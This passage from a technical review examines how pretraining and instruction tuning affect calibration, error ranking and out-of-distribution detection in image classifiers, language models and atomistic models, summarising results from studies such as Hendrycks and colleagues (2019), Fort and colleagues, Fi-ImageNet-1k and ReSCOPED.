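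Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Unfamiliar images usually lower accuracy more than confidence, which narrows the gap if the model was underconfident to begin with. Suppose a model is 86% accurate and 77% confident on ordinary photographs, and 72% accurate and 70% confident on damaged ones. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, but only because accuracy falls by 14 points while confidence falls by 7.

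Minderer and colleagues had already described this effect in 2021. When they used temperature scaling to remove the initial differences in confidence, calibration error rose in every model as the images were more severely corrupted, including in one model that had previously seemed to be an exception. A low calibration error on altered images can therefore mean that the model was underconfident on ordinary ones.

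Cancellation probably does not explain everything. Hekler and colleagues found that altered images pushed the newer models only slightly towards overconfidence, but pushed the older models more strongly. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely damaged images and on ImageNet-A. Its confidence must have fallen considerably as its accuracy did, which is an advantage over a network that remains nearly certain of its wrong answers.

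### The medical results

Hekler and colleagues tested whether these findings hold outside ImageNet by fine-tuning a ResNet, a ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT, all pretrained on ImageNet, on four medical datasets. These contained 780 ultrasound images of breast tissue, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 scans of the retina.

Although all the networks were pretrained, the ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than the ViT and BEiT on all four collections. The first two are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, while the other two are Transformers, which process the image as a sequence of patches. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit medical images because diagnosis often depends on small, local details.

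The newer models also no longer behaved unusually on altered images. When Hekler and colleagues artificially damaged the skin photographs, calibration error rose with classification error in every network. BEiT's calibration worsened least, and ConvNeXt had the lowest calibration error overall.

Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training methods, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from architecture. The medical results support the claim about architecture, since the same architectures behaved differently on medical images. The role of pretraining is less certain. The medical networks also started from pretrained weights, so pretraining alone was not enough. The pretraining images may have to resemble those of the task, but the difference could also come from the fine-tuning recipe or the amount of labelled data, which both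 changed between ImageNet and the medical collections.

### Language models before and after instruction tuning

Recent studies of large language models mostly compare stages of training. A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good answers, and often through further training on human preferences. These studies show how later training affects a pretrained model's calibration, but not how that model would compare with one trained from scratch on the same task.

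In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the answer letters. They tested the tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks who is speaking, to separate its effect from that of tuning. The last three columns give expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

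| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
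| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but less well calibrated. It raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. The smaller Gemma model's ECE of 42.1 points is about what one would expect from a model that is right 58% of the time and assigns almost 100% confidence to every answer.

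The Brier score became worse in all six pairs, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration. This score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and it improves with both better accuracy and better calibration.

One explanation that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite is that reward models, which score answers during training on human preferences, tend to give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the confidence measure.

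Base models are well calibrated mainly in the probabilities they assign to their answers. Predicting text well evidently does not teach them to state their confidence accurately. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six base models to give their confidence as a percentage, ECE ranged from 17 to 52 points. The instruction-tuned models did worse, at 41 to 71 points with the chat format.

### Confidence when accuracy is equal

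Instruction tuning usually changes accuracy, but comparing the tuned and base models' confidence in the same answers rules out accuracy as an explanation for any difference. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions that required a written answer. It took the answers of three tuned models and calculated the average probability per token (piece of text), first under the tuned model and then under its base model. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, switching to the base model's probabilities reduced ECE from 17.3 to 3.1 points for Llama 3.1, from 34.1 to 11.2 for Qwen2.5 and from 21.2 to 2.7 for Olmo2.

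Olmo2's developers have also published versions of the model from different stages of tuning. Tan and colleagues found worse calibration after every kind of tuning they examined. They cite earlier work in which overconfidence increased with the number of weights that tuning could change. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on very rare classes, full fine-tuning similarly did more damage than lightweight fine-tuning.

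The base models' probabilities were much less reliable on two other question sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, where ECE was still between 21 and 32 points for the same three pairs. Base models are therefore better calibrated than their tuned versions, but not well calibrated on every task.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) also compares models with nearly equal accuracy. The models classified sentences from medical abstracts as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. The base models Pythia 7B and 12B were right 25.1% and 23.1% of the time, no better than guessing, and had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 13.1 and 14.9 points. Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia, was about as accurate at the same two sizes (24.0% and 21.2%), but its ECEs were much higher, at 36.3 and 56.4 points.

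Pythia was fairly well calibrated even though it could not do the task. It gave the four options nearly equal probabilities, as a model that cannot do the task should. Dolly could not do it either, but was often far more confident.

The same experiment includes what appears to be a badly overconfident base model. The model, listed as qwen-7b-base, gave most of its answers more than 95% confidence but was right only 32.8% of the time, with an ECE of 49.3 points. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues describe it as instruction-tuned despite its name, and the result is an exception to the usual pattern only if that description is wrong. Tan and colleagues' results on harder questions are firmer evidence that a base model's probabilities can be unreliable.

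### Ranking errors and predicting their size

An uncertainty estimate is useful for ranking if the predictions with the highest uncertainty tend to have the largest errors. It is well calibrated if its size matches the size of the errors. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking. A chemist who can check only 50 predictions needs a good ranking to find the most doubtful ones. Knowing the safety margin for a single prediction requires good calibration.

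Two 2026 studies of atomistic models show why this distinction matters for pretraining. These networks predict the energy of a group of atoms from their types and positions, replacing slow quantum physics calculations. They output numbers instead of classes, so an uncertainty estimate is a predicted error, usually expressed as a variance.

Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained some networks from scratch on 5,000 energies from a very accurate method that requires a lot of computation. They pretrained others on 50,000 energies from a method that requires less computation, then fine-tuned them on the accurate energies. Each model was an ensemble of ten networks that each predicted an energy and a variance. The total uncertainty was the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted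 energies.

They measured ranking with a rank correlation, which is 1 when uncertainties and errors are in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For calibration, they sorted the predictions into 15 bins by predicted variance V, and compared V with the average squared error E in each bin:

calibration error = average over bins of |V − E| / V.

Values above 1 must come from overconfidence, because a bin can add at most 1 before averaging when its predicted variance is too large, but any amount when that variance is too small.

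| Test inputs | Ranking, from scratch | Ranking, pretrained | Calibration error, from scratch | Calibration error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known molecules in new arrangements | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| New molecules | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Low-energy arrangements, as in training | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| High-energy arrangements, unlike training | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 2.97 |

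Pretraining improved the ranking of errors on all four test sets. It also slightly improved calibration on three of them, but calibration became much worse on high-energy arrangements. If the pretrained model was overconfident in every bin there, a calibration error of 2.97 means that squared errors averaged about four times the predicted variance, so typical errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model still ranked its errors better on this test set than on the others, so its predicted uncertainties helped identify the arrangements with the largest errors but greatly underestimated the size of those errors.

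The pretrained model was also more accurate, and it had learned from ten times as many arrangements, including the 5,000 in the accurate set. Tolloso and colleagues therefore cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the extra data.

They did address unequal schedules by using the version of each network from the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out data. Networks trained from scratch took 30 to 111 epochs to reach that point, while pretrained networks took only one to three epochs of fine-tuning.

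Longer training worsened calibration both with and without pretraining, but it did so faster with pretraining. The problem was mainly in the variances that the individual networks predicted. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning, the calibration error of these variances reached about 80 on new molecules and 200 on high-energy arrangements, compared with about 14 and 70 after 300 epochs of training from scratch. The disagreement among the ten networks remained more stable, so the calibration of the total uncertainty worsened less.

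Tolloso and colleagues think each network learns to predict variances from its errors on the training data. As those errors shrink, so do the predicted variances, even though errors on new data stay about the same size. Classifiers become overconfident in much the same way when they continue to lower the training loss after accuracy has stopped improving. This explanation also suggests a risk in the 2019 approach. Pretraining may give good calibration when fine-tuning is short, but a pretrained network could quickly lose that advantage if it trains for too long.

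Better ranking was useful even without better calibration. In a further experiment, Tolloso and colleagues used each model's uncertainty to select 500 of 2,500 high-energy arrangements, then continued training the model on accurate energies for those 500. Compared with selecting 500 at random, this reduced the pretrained model's error by an additional 2.3 to 2.5 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, but reduced the error of the model trained from scratch by only an additional 0.8 to 1.6.

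Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, tested a narrower use of pretraining. They left two existing atomistic models unchanged and trained separate, smaller estimators to predict those models' errors. Some estimators trained only on the target task, estimating errors in the models' predictions of how strongly molecules bind to surfaces, while others first trained on a large collection of materials. Three types of estimator, two atomistic models and two datasets gave 12 comparisons.

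The pretrained estimators ranked errors significantly better in five of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the benefit is probably real, though far from universal. It was more common on the larger dataset. In some cases, pretraining turned a negative correlation between uncertainty and error, where the estimator was most certain about the worst predictions, into a positive one.

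Calibration did not differ significantly between the pretrained estimators and those trained from scratch. But Schmid and colleagues measured it after conformal prediction, a correction that rescales uncertainties to match the errors on a separate set of examples. This may have removed an existing difference in calibration. It could not have removed a difference in ranking, because multiplying all the uncertainties by one number leaves their order almost unchanged, even after combining the uncertainties for the molecule, the surface and the two together.

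## Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Recognising inputs from outside the training data depends more on how a model ranks inputs by confidence than on how well calibrated it is. The model can be overconfident on every input, as long as it is less confident on unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining improves this ranking, and later studies reported much larger gains on some tests. But the pretrained networks in the later studies often had a different architecture from the earlier networks, and may already have learned about the "unfamiliar" objects during pretraining.

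### From a score to a decision

A detector first computes a score for the input. It then compares the score with a threshold and either accepts the input as familiar or rejects it. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence in its top answer:

score(x) = max over c of p(c | x),

where p(c | x) is the probability of class c for input x. With a threshold of 0.6, a dog-breed app would accept a picture whose most likely breed had a probability of 0.8 and reject one whose most likely breed had a probability of 0.4.

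The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2018, uses the features instead of the final probabilities. Let f(x) be the features of input x, and let μ_c be the average features of the training images in class c. The matrix S describes how the features of the N training images vary around their class averages:

S = (1/N) × sum over training images i of (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the class of image i.

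The score is then the distance to the nearest class average:

d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input. Multiplying by S⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar images vary little. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the class average in the first feature has a distance of 25, while one 5 units away in the second has a distance of 0.25.

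Raising the confidence threshold can reject more unfamiliar images, but also more familiar ones. Suppose a network's confidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on three familiar images, and 0.7 and 0.5 on two unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.75 rejects both unfamiliar images but also one familiar image. If the threshold is lowered to 0.55, all the familiar images are accepted, but so is one unfamiliar image.

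AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. Here, it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets lower confidence than a random familiar one. The example has six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. Only one pair, 0.6 and 0.7, is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%, compared with 50% for random scores.

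Two other measures are common. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better and random scores give 95%. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects what share of the rejected inputs are unfamiliar as the threshold changes. It also depends on the share of test inputs that are unfamiliar, and random scores give an AUPR equal to that share.

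### The 2019 detection results

Hendrycks and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability. The familiar images came from the test set of the dataset each network had trained on. The unfamiliar ones came from several sources, including random noise, textures and photographs of scenes. The table averages over these sources and five runs.

| Measure | Familiar dataset | From scratch | Pretrained |
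|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| AUROC | CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% |
| AUROC | Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% |
| AUPR | CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 73.5% |
| AUPR | CIFAR-100 | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| AUPR | Tiny ImageNet | 30.8% | 31.0% |

On CIFAR-100, pretraining cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 30.6% to 16.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, the share fell only from 28.2% to 26.1%, and AUPR rose by just 0.2 points, which may not be a real improvement. Yet pretraining more than halved the calibration error on Tiny ImageNet. A network's confidence can therefore become much more realistic on familiar images without being much more useful for detecting unfamiliar ones.

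The small gain on Tiny ImageNet may be due to the choice of pretraining classes. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded Tiny ImageNet's classes from the pretraining data but kept those that resemble CIFAR's, so the CIFAR networks had already been trained on many of the kinds of objects they later had to classify. This explanation is uncertain because the datasets also differ in resolution and number of classes.

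Hendrycks and colleagues don't report classification accuracies with these results. Pretraining probably raised accuracy on CIFAR, as it did in several other experiments, and higher accuracy alone might improve detection.

### Near and far cases

Unfamiliar inputs vary in how closely they resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset are a far case, while CIFAR-10 images are a near case because both CIFAR datasets contain animals and vehicles, though in different classes.

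Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, focused on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100. The best earlier method had separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of about 85%. Their best network, which combined a Vision Transformer (ViT) with a ResNet-50, reached 96%. When Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves, they also scored about 96%.

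The earlier 85% came from a different kind of model, so the 11-point rise isn't a comparison of the same network with and without pretraining. The table shows why this matters, with results from other architectures. All the networks in it started from ImageNet-21k weights. BiT is a family of pretrained ResNets, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor a Transformer's attention layers.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
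|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, wide ResNet-101 | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT with ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

The ResNet-50 did worse than the earlier method, even though it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the same large dataset used for the ViT. Pretraining on that dataset was therefore not enough by itself to produce the record result.

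Fort and colleagues also raised the AUROC on a genomics benchmark from 66% to 77% with a BERT-style Transformer pretrained without labels. The 66% again came from an earlier method, so the gain may be partly due to the change of model.

In *OODformer*, Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast between near and far cases. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar inputs. The table compares their method's AUROC with the best of the earlier methods they list.

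| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Best earlier method | Pretrained ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (far) | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 78.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (far) | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 93.4% | 98.6% |

Near cases improved more, partly because far cases had almost no room to improve. Koner and colleagues attribute the gains to the Transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an image. But they pretrained every Transformer they used, so their comparison with earlier methods cannot separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

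### Features the task does not require

The other reason near cases gain more is that training on the target task may not teach a network to recognise the relevant differences. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs, which were not in the training data, overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than chance.

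A network trained from scratch to distinguish cats from trucks can rely on fur and four legs, without learning how cats differ from dogs. A network pretrained on a thousand classes, including many breeds of dog, has already learned such differences. If fine-tuning preserves those features, a detector can use them to recognise a dog as unfamiliar. House numbers differ from animals in so many ways that a detector can often recognise them as unfamiliar even without such detailed features.

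Li and colleagues argue that this is a basic flaw in using a classifier for detection. A classifier's confidence measures how clearly an input belongs to one known class rather than another, not whether it belongs to any of them. A photograph that shows two ImageNet objects, for example, is familiar but hard to assign to a single class. In their tests, detectors based on the network's outputs separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks also made the opposite error and were as confident on images of striped textures as on familiar photographs.

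To find out how much pretraining can help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. Real detectors do not have examples of the unfamiliar images, so this "oracle" estimates the best result possible with a given set of features. Larger models with more pretraining came closer to perfect separation, but only slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

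Real detectors fell well short of the oracle. Much of the gap came from feature directions that varied but didn't help identify unfamiliar images. With four networks trained on ImageNet, using only the most helpful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Pretraining can therefore add useful features without making it clear which ones a detector should use.

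### Matched networks on a harder test

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compare networks with and without extra pretraining more directly. Their test consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that do not belong to any of its 1,000 classes. The images include a black-footed cat labelled "lynx", a concert tuba labelled "French horn" and a cloudy sky labelled "wool". Annotators compared each image with the most similar ImageNet classes and kept it only if they agreed on a specific name for it outside those classes.

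The unfamiliar images in Fi-ImageNet-1k came from the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector is less able to rely on differences in style or resolution. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, EVA-02, a large image model, wrongly accepted 65.0% of the unfamiliar images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 16.9% of those in NINCO, another carefully checked benchmark.

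Seven of the networks came in two versions, one trained only on ordinary ImageNet and the other pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For each version, the table lists classification accuracy and the lowest FPR@95 among 21 detection methods.

| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet only | Accuracy, ImageNet-21k first | FPR@95, ImageNet only | FPR@95, ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, 224 pixels | 87.1% | 88.9% | 80.8% | 79.5% |
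| DeiT3, 384 pixels | 88.1% | 89.6% | 78.6% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 89.2% | 76.9% | 75.1% |
| SwinV2 | 87.6% | 89.2% | 76.9% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.6% | 89.1% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| BiT | 81.8% | 86.0% | 82.4% | 75.4% |
| ViT | 84.6% | 89.3% | 79.7% | 69.0% |

Pretraining lowered FPR@95 in all seven pairs, by an average of 4.7 points. With only 655 images, the standard error of a single result can be almost 2 points, so the three smallest differences are weak evidence on their own. That all seven pairs agree is stronger evidence, although the pairs share the same test images, so they are not independent.

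Even the best of the 30 classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, a linear probe on DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. The choice of score also affects how much pretraining appears to help. With the maximum softmax probability, an ImageNet-only ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 71.8%, while seven networks with more pretraining had AUROCs of 71.7% to 75.7%. With a refined version of the Mahalanobis distance, the ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 74.2% and EVA-02 had one of 84.2%. These networks also differ in size and architecture, but the results suggest that softmax scores miss some of what pretraining adds to the features.

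Image-text models did better when researchers also gave them names for things outside the known classes. These models compare an image with written names, so a detector can calculate

score(x) = A / (A + B),

where A is the image's total similarity to the names of the known classes and B its total similarity to the extra names. Both totals use exponentiated similarities, much as the softmax function does. If a photograph of a concert tuba matches "concert tuba" better than "French horn", its score falls.

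Rozumnyi and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.4 to name 20 things easily confused with each ImageNet class. Adding these names lowered the average FPR@95 of eight image-text models from 77.8% to 58.6%. The best result, which also used names from a dictionary, was 51.2%. When they instead supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, which a real detector would not have, the average fell to 13.8%. These models' features therefore contain most of the necessary information, much as Li and colleagues found for image classifiers in their oracle experiments. The detectors lack a way to predict which differences will be relevant.

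### Whether higher accuracy explains the gains

A more accurate classifier usually separates the known classes more clearly. It is then less likely to give familiar images the low confidence that a detector treats as a warning. Vaze, Han and colleagues raised the possibility that accuracy is what matters most in the title of a 2022 paper, *Open-set recognition: A good closed-set classifier is all you need?*

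Accuracy could explain much of the improvement on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Across the classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, more accurate ones tended to have lower FPR@95 (correlation −0.61). Pretraining raised accuracy in all seven matched pairs, by 2.3 points on average. The ViT and BiT gained the most accuracy and also had the largest improvements in detection. A straight line fitted to the seven pairs implies that detection would improve by only about 0.1 points for a network whose accuracy did not change. But with so few pairs, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

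ConvNeXt's result is harder to explain this way. Its accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, but its FPR@95 fell by 6.8. One DeiT3 network had the same rise in accuracy, but its FPR@95 fell by only 1.5.

The type of pretraining also appears to matter, even when accuracy is nearly equal. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested two ViTs that started from CLIP-style pretraining, with and without intermediate training on a version of ImageNet with about 12,000 classes. The intermediate training lowered FPR@95 by an average of 3.4 points and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

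Fort and colleagues compared how well two ViTs, one pretrained on labelled images and the other on unlabelled images, separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. To make the comparison fairer, they stopped fine-tuning the label-trained network early, at an accuracy of 88.7%, close to the other's 89.0%. The label-trained network reached an AUROC of 93.1% with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 88.8% for the self-supervised one. The difference was larger with softmax scores, at 88.8% to 81.3%.

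Architecture has a separate effect. In Fort and colleagues' experiment, the wide ResNet-101 classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the plain ViT, but its AUROC was 5.4 points lower with the Mahalanobis distance and 8.2 points lower with softmax scores.

Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs. But these comparisons at equal accuracy are all between pretrained networks, so they show that one kind of pretraining can be better than another, not how a pretrained network would compare with an equally accurate one trained from scratch.

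The closest such comparison on Fi-ImageNet-1k is between a small ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k and a larger one trained only on ImageNet, both of which were 87.6% accurate. The pretrained network had an FPR@95 of 74.0% and the other had 76.0%, but this difference is about the size of the standard error, and the networks also differed in image resolution. The AUROCs were further apart, at 77.6% for the pretrained network and 74.2% for the other, so pretraining may have had a small benefit beyond its effect on accuracy.

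### Detection without labels or fine-tuning

Fort and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on labelled images, and their Mahalanobis distance also used the labels to calculate class averages. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether either step is necessary. They froze each pretrained network, calculated the features of unlabelled familiar images, and trained detectors on those features alone.

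One of their detectors is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. It uses a single average μ and a single covariance matrix for all the familiar images:

d(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ).

The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and in doing so learns how to shift a point towards more typical examples. ReSCOPED compares the size of that shift at a given point with how quickly the shift changes nearby. The ratio tends to be similar for familiar inputs, so an unusual value suggests an unfamiliar one. Barkley and colleagues chose the amount of noise using photographs of house numbers and faces, then kept it fixed in all their experiments. They also shrank the pictures in the small-image datasets to the same resolution before enlarging them, so that differences in sharpness would not reveal which inputs were unfamiliar.

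With a frozen DINOv3 network, ReSCOPED separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 94.3%, close to the 96% that Fort and colleagues obtained with full fine-tuning. Neither DINOv3's self-supervised pretraining nor the detector used CIFAR-100's labels. The detection involved no classifier, so higher accuracy after fine-tuning can't explain this result.

Across 59 combinations of network and task, better pretrained networks generally improved detection with both methods. The choice of method also mattered less with better networks. With weaker ones, which method worked better depended on the dataset, but the two performed almost equally well with the larger DINOv3 image models and Qwen3 language models. Stronger features seem to make unfamiliar inputs easier to find using quite different kinds of measurement. The comparison covers only pretrained models of different quality, so it doesn't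 show how useful features from a network trained from scratch on the target task would be.

The evidence from text is more mixed. Fort and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hendrycks and others in which pretrained Transformers improved detection in language tasks. Barkley and colleagues found strong results with Qwen3 without labels or fine-tuning. With the older BERT, however, ReSCOPED was better at recognising requests outside a known set of intents, but worse than the Mahalanobis distance at recognising sentences from a collection other than the familiar film reviews.

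A pretrained language model can also fail badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested BART on deciding whether the first sentence of a pair supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on the familiar dataset, Multi-NLI. Random scores would have given an FPR@95 of 95%. Using BART's confidence as the score gave an FPR@95 above 95% on SNLI, another collection of such pairs, and above 92% on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

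This failure is more serious for QNLI than for SNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so a good model might classify SNLI's sentence pairs correctly and have no need to reject them. QNLI is a different task, for which Multi-NLI's labels would make little sense. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a model should handle a change in its inputs or report it.

### Overlap with the pretraining data

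An input that is unfamiliar to the final classifier may be familiar to the pretrained network. For example, the unfamiliar images for a CIFAR-100 classifier may come from CIFAR-10, which contains cats, dogs, ships and other things that are also in ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet labels has therefore already learned to recognise much of what the detector should treat as new.

In their 2019 study, Hendrycks and colleagues used no images from Downsampled ImageNet as unfamiliar test inputs. The unfamiliar inputs therefore did not repeat photographs from pretraining, but they could still show the same kinds of thing. For example, ImageNet has classes for valleys and honeycombs, and the unfamiliar test images included scenes and textures. The researchers also removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes from the pretraining data, which reduced the overlap between pretraining and the familiar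 images.

Some later benchmarks certainly overlap with the pretraining data. ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD take their unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on all of ImageNet-21k has already trained on those classes with labels, and probably on the same photographs. Fi-ImageNet-1k avoids reusing ImageNet-21k photographs by design, but Rozumnyi and colleagues did not check whether ImageNet-21k includes its 522 unfamiliar classes. If it includes many, prior training on them may explain part of the average 4.7-point gain.

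The published results don't show how large this effect is. On ImageNet-OOD, a ViT pretrained with ImageNet-21k labels had an FPR@95 of 33.5%, better than the 38.4% of DINOv3, a much larger model pretrained without labels. On NINCO, DINOv3 did better, with 18.1% against the ViT's 24.2%. The ViT's prior training on ImageNet-OOD's classes could explain the reversal, but the two networks differ in many other ways, and the pattern is not consistent across the other benchmarks.

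A different kind of overlap makes detectors look worse than they are. Some supposedly unfamiliar images in older benchmarks contain ImageNet objects, and a detector that rightly accepts them is marked wrong. The NINCO paper provides hand-checked samples from 11 such benchmarks with these images removed. EVA-02's average FPR@95 was 22.6% on the full benchmarks and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On one benchmark, a collection of species, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%.

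Whether overlap with the pretraining data is a problem depends on how people will use the detector. When users give a dog-breed app a picture without a dog, it will mostly show something ordinary, such as a sofa or a cat. The app benefits if the network learned about these objects in pretraining, and a test with similar objects is realistic. A hospital may need the detector to flag a disease or imaging fault that was absent from the pretraining data. High scores on pictures of cats and trucks would be weak evidence that the detector will work well there.

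A direct test could use the network that Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) pretrained without the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning that network on CIFAR-100 and testing it on CIFAR-10 would show how well it detects objects missing from both stages of training. Comparing it with a network pretrained on all 1,000 classes would give an estimate of how much the overlap contributes.

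## What causes the gains

The pretrained networks in the 2019 study differed from those trained from scratch in several ways. They trained on the target task for less time and at a lower learning rate, had already learned from more than a million other images, and started with useful features. They may also have started with more realistic confidence. Testing each possible cause requires a different control experiment.

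| Possible cause | How it could help | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, gentler training | Less time to memorise wrong labels or inflate confidence | Stop training from scratch at its best point |
| More data | Experience of more kinds of images | Pretrain on the target task's own images |
| Better features | Classes already partly separated before training on labels | Keep the images and schedule equal, or freeze the features |
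| Starting confidence | No overconfidence to correct at the start | Pretrain on random noise |

The causes can also work together. The 2019 study's short schedule and low learning rate were practical only because the network already had good features. A network with random weights would learn little in ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001.

### What early stopping recovers

If the shorter schedule explains the 2019 gain with noisy labels, a network trained from scratch should do about as well as a pretrained one when training stops before it memorises the wrong labels.

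Early stopping can work very well on easy images. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a four-layer network from scratch on MNIST's handwritten digits after replacing some labels at random. After 200 epochs, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did poorly on new digits. When they stopped training early, it gave nearly 100% of the training images their true labels, even with half of the labels corrupted.

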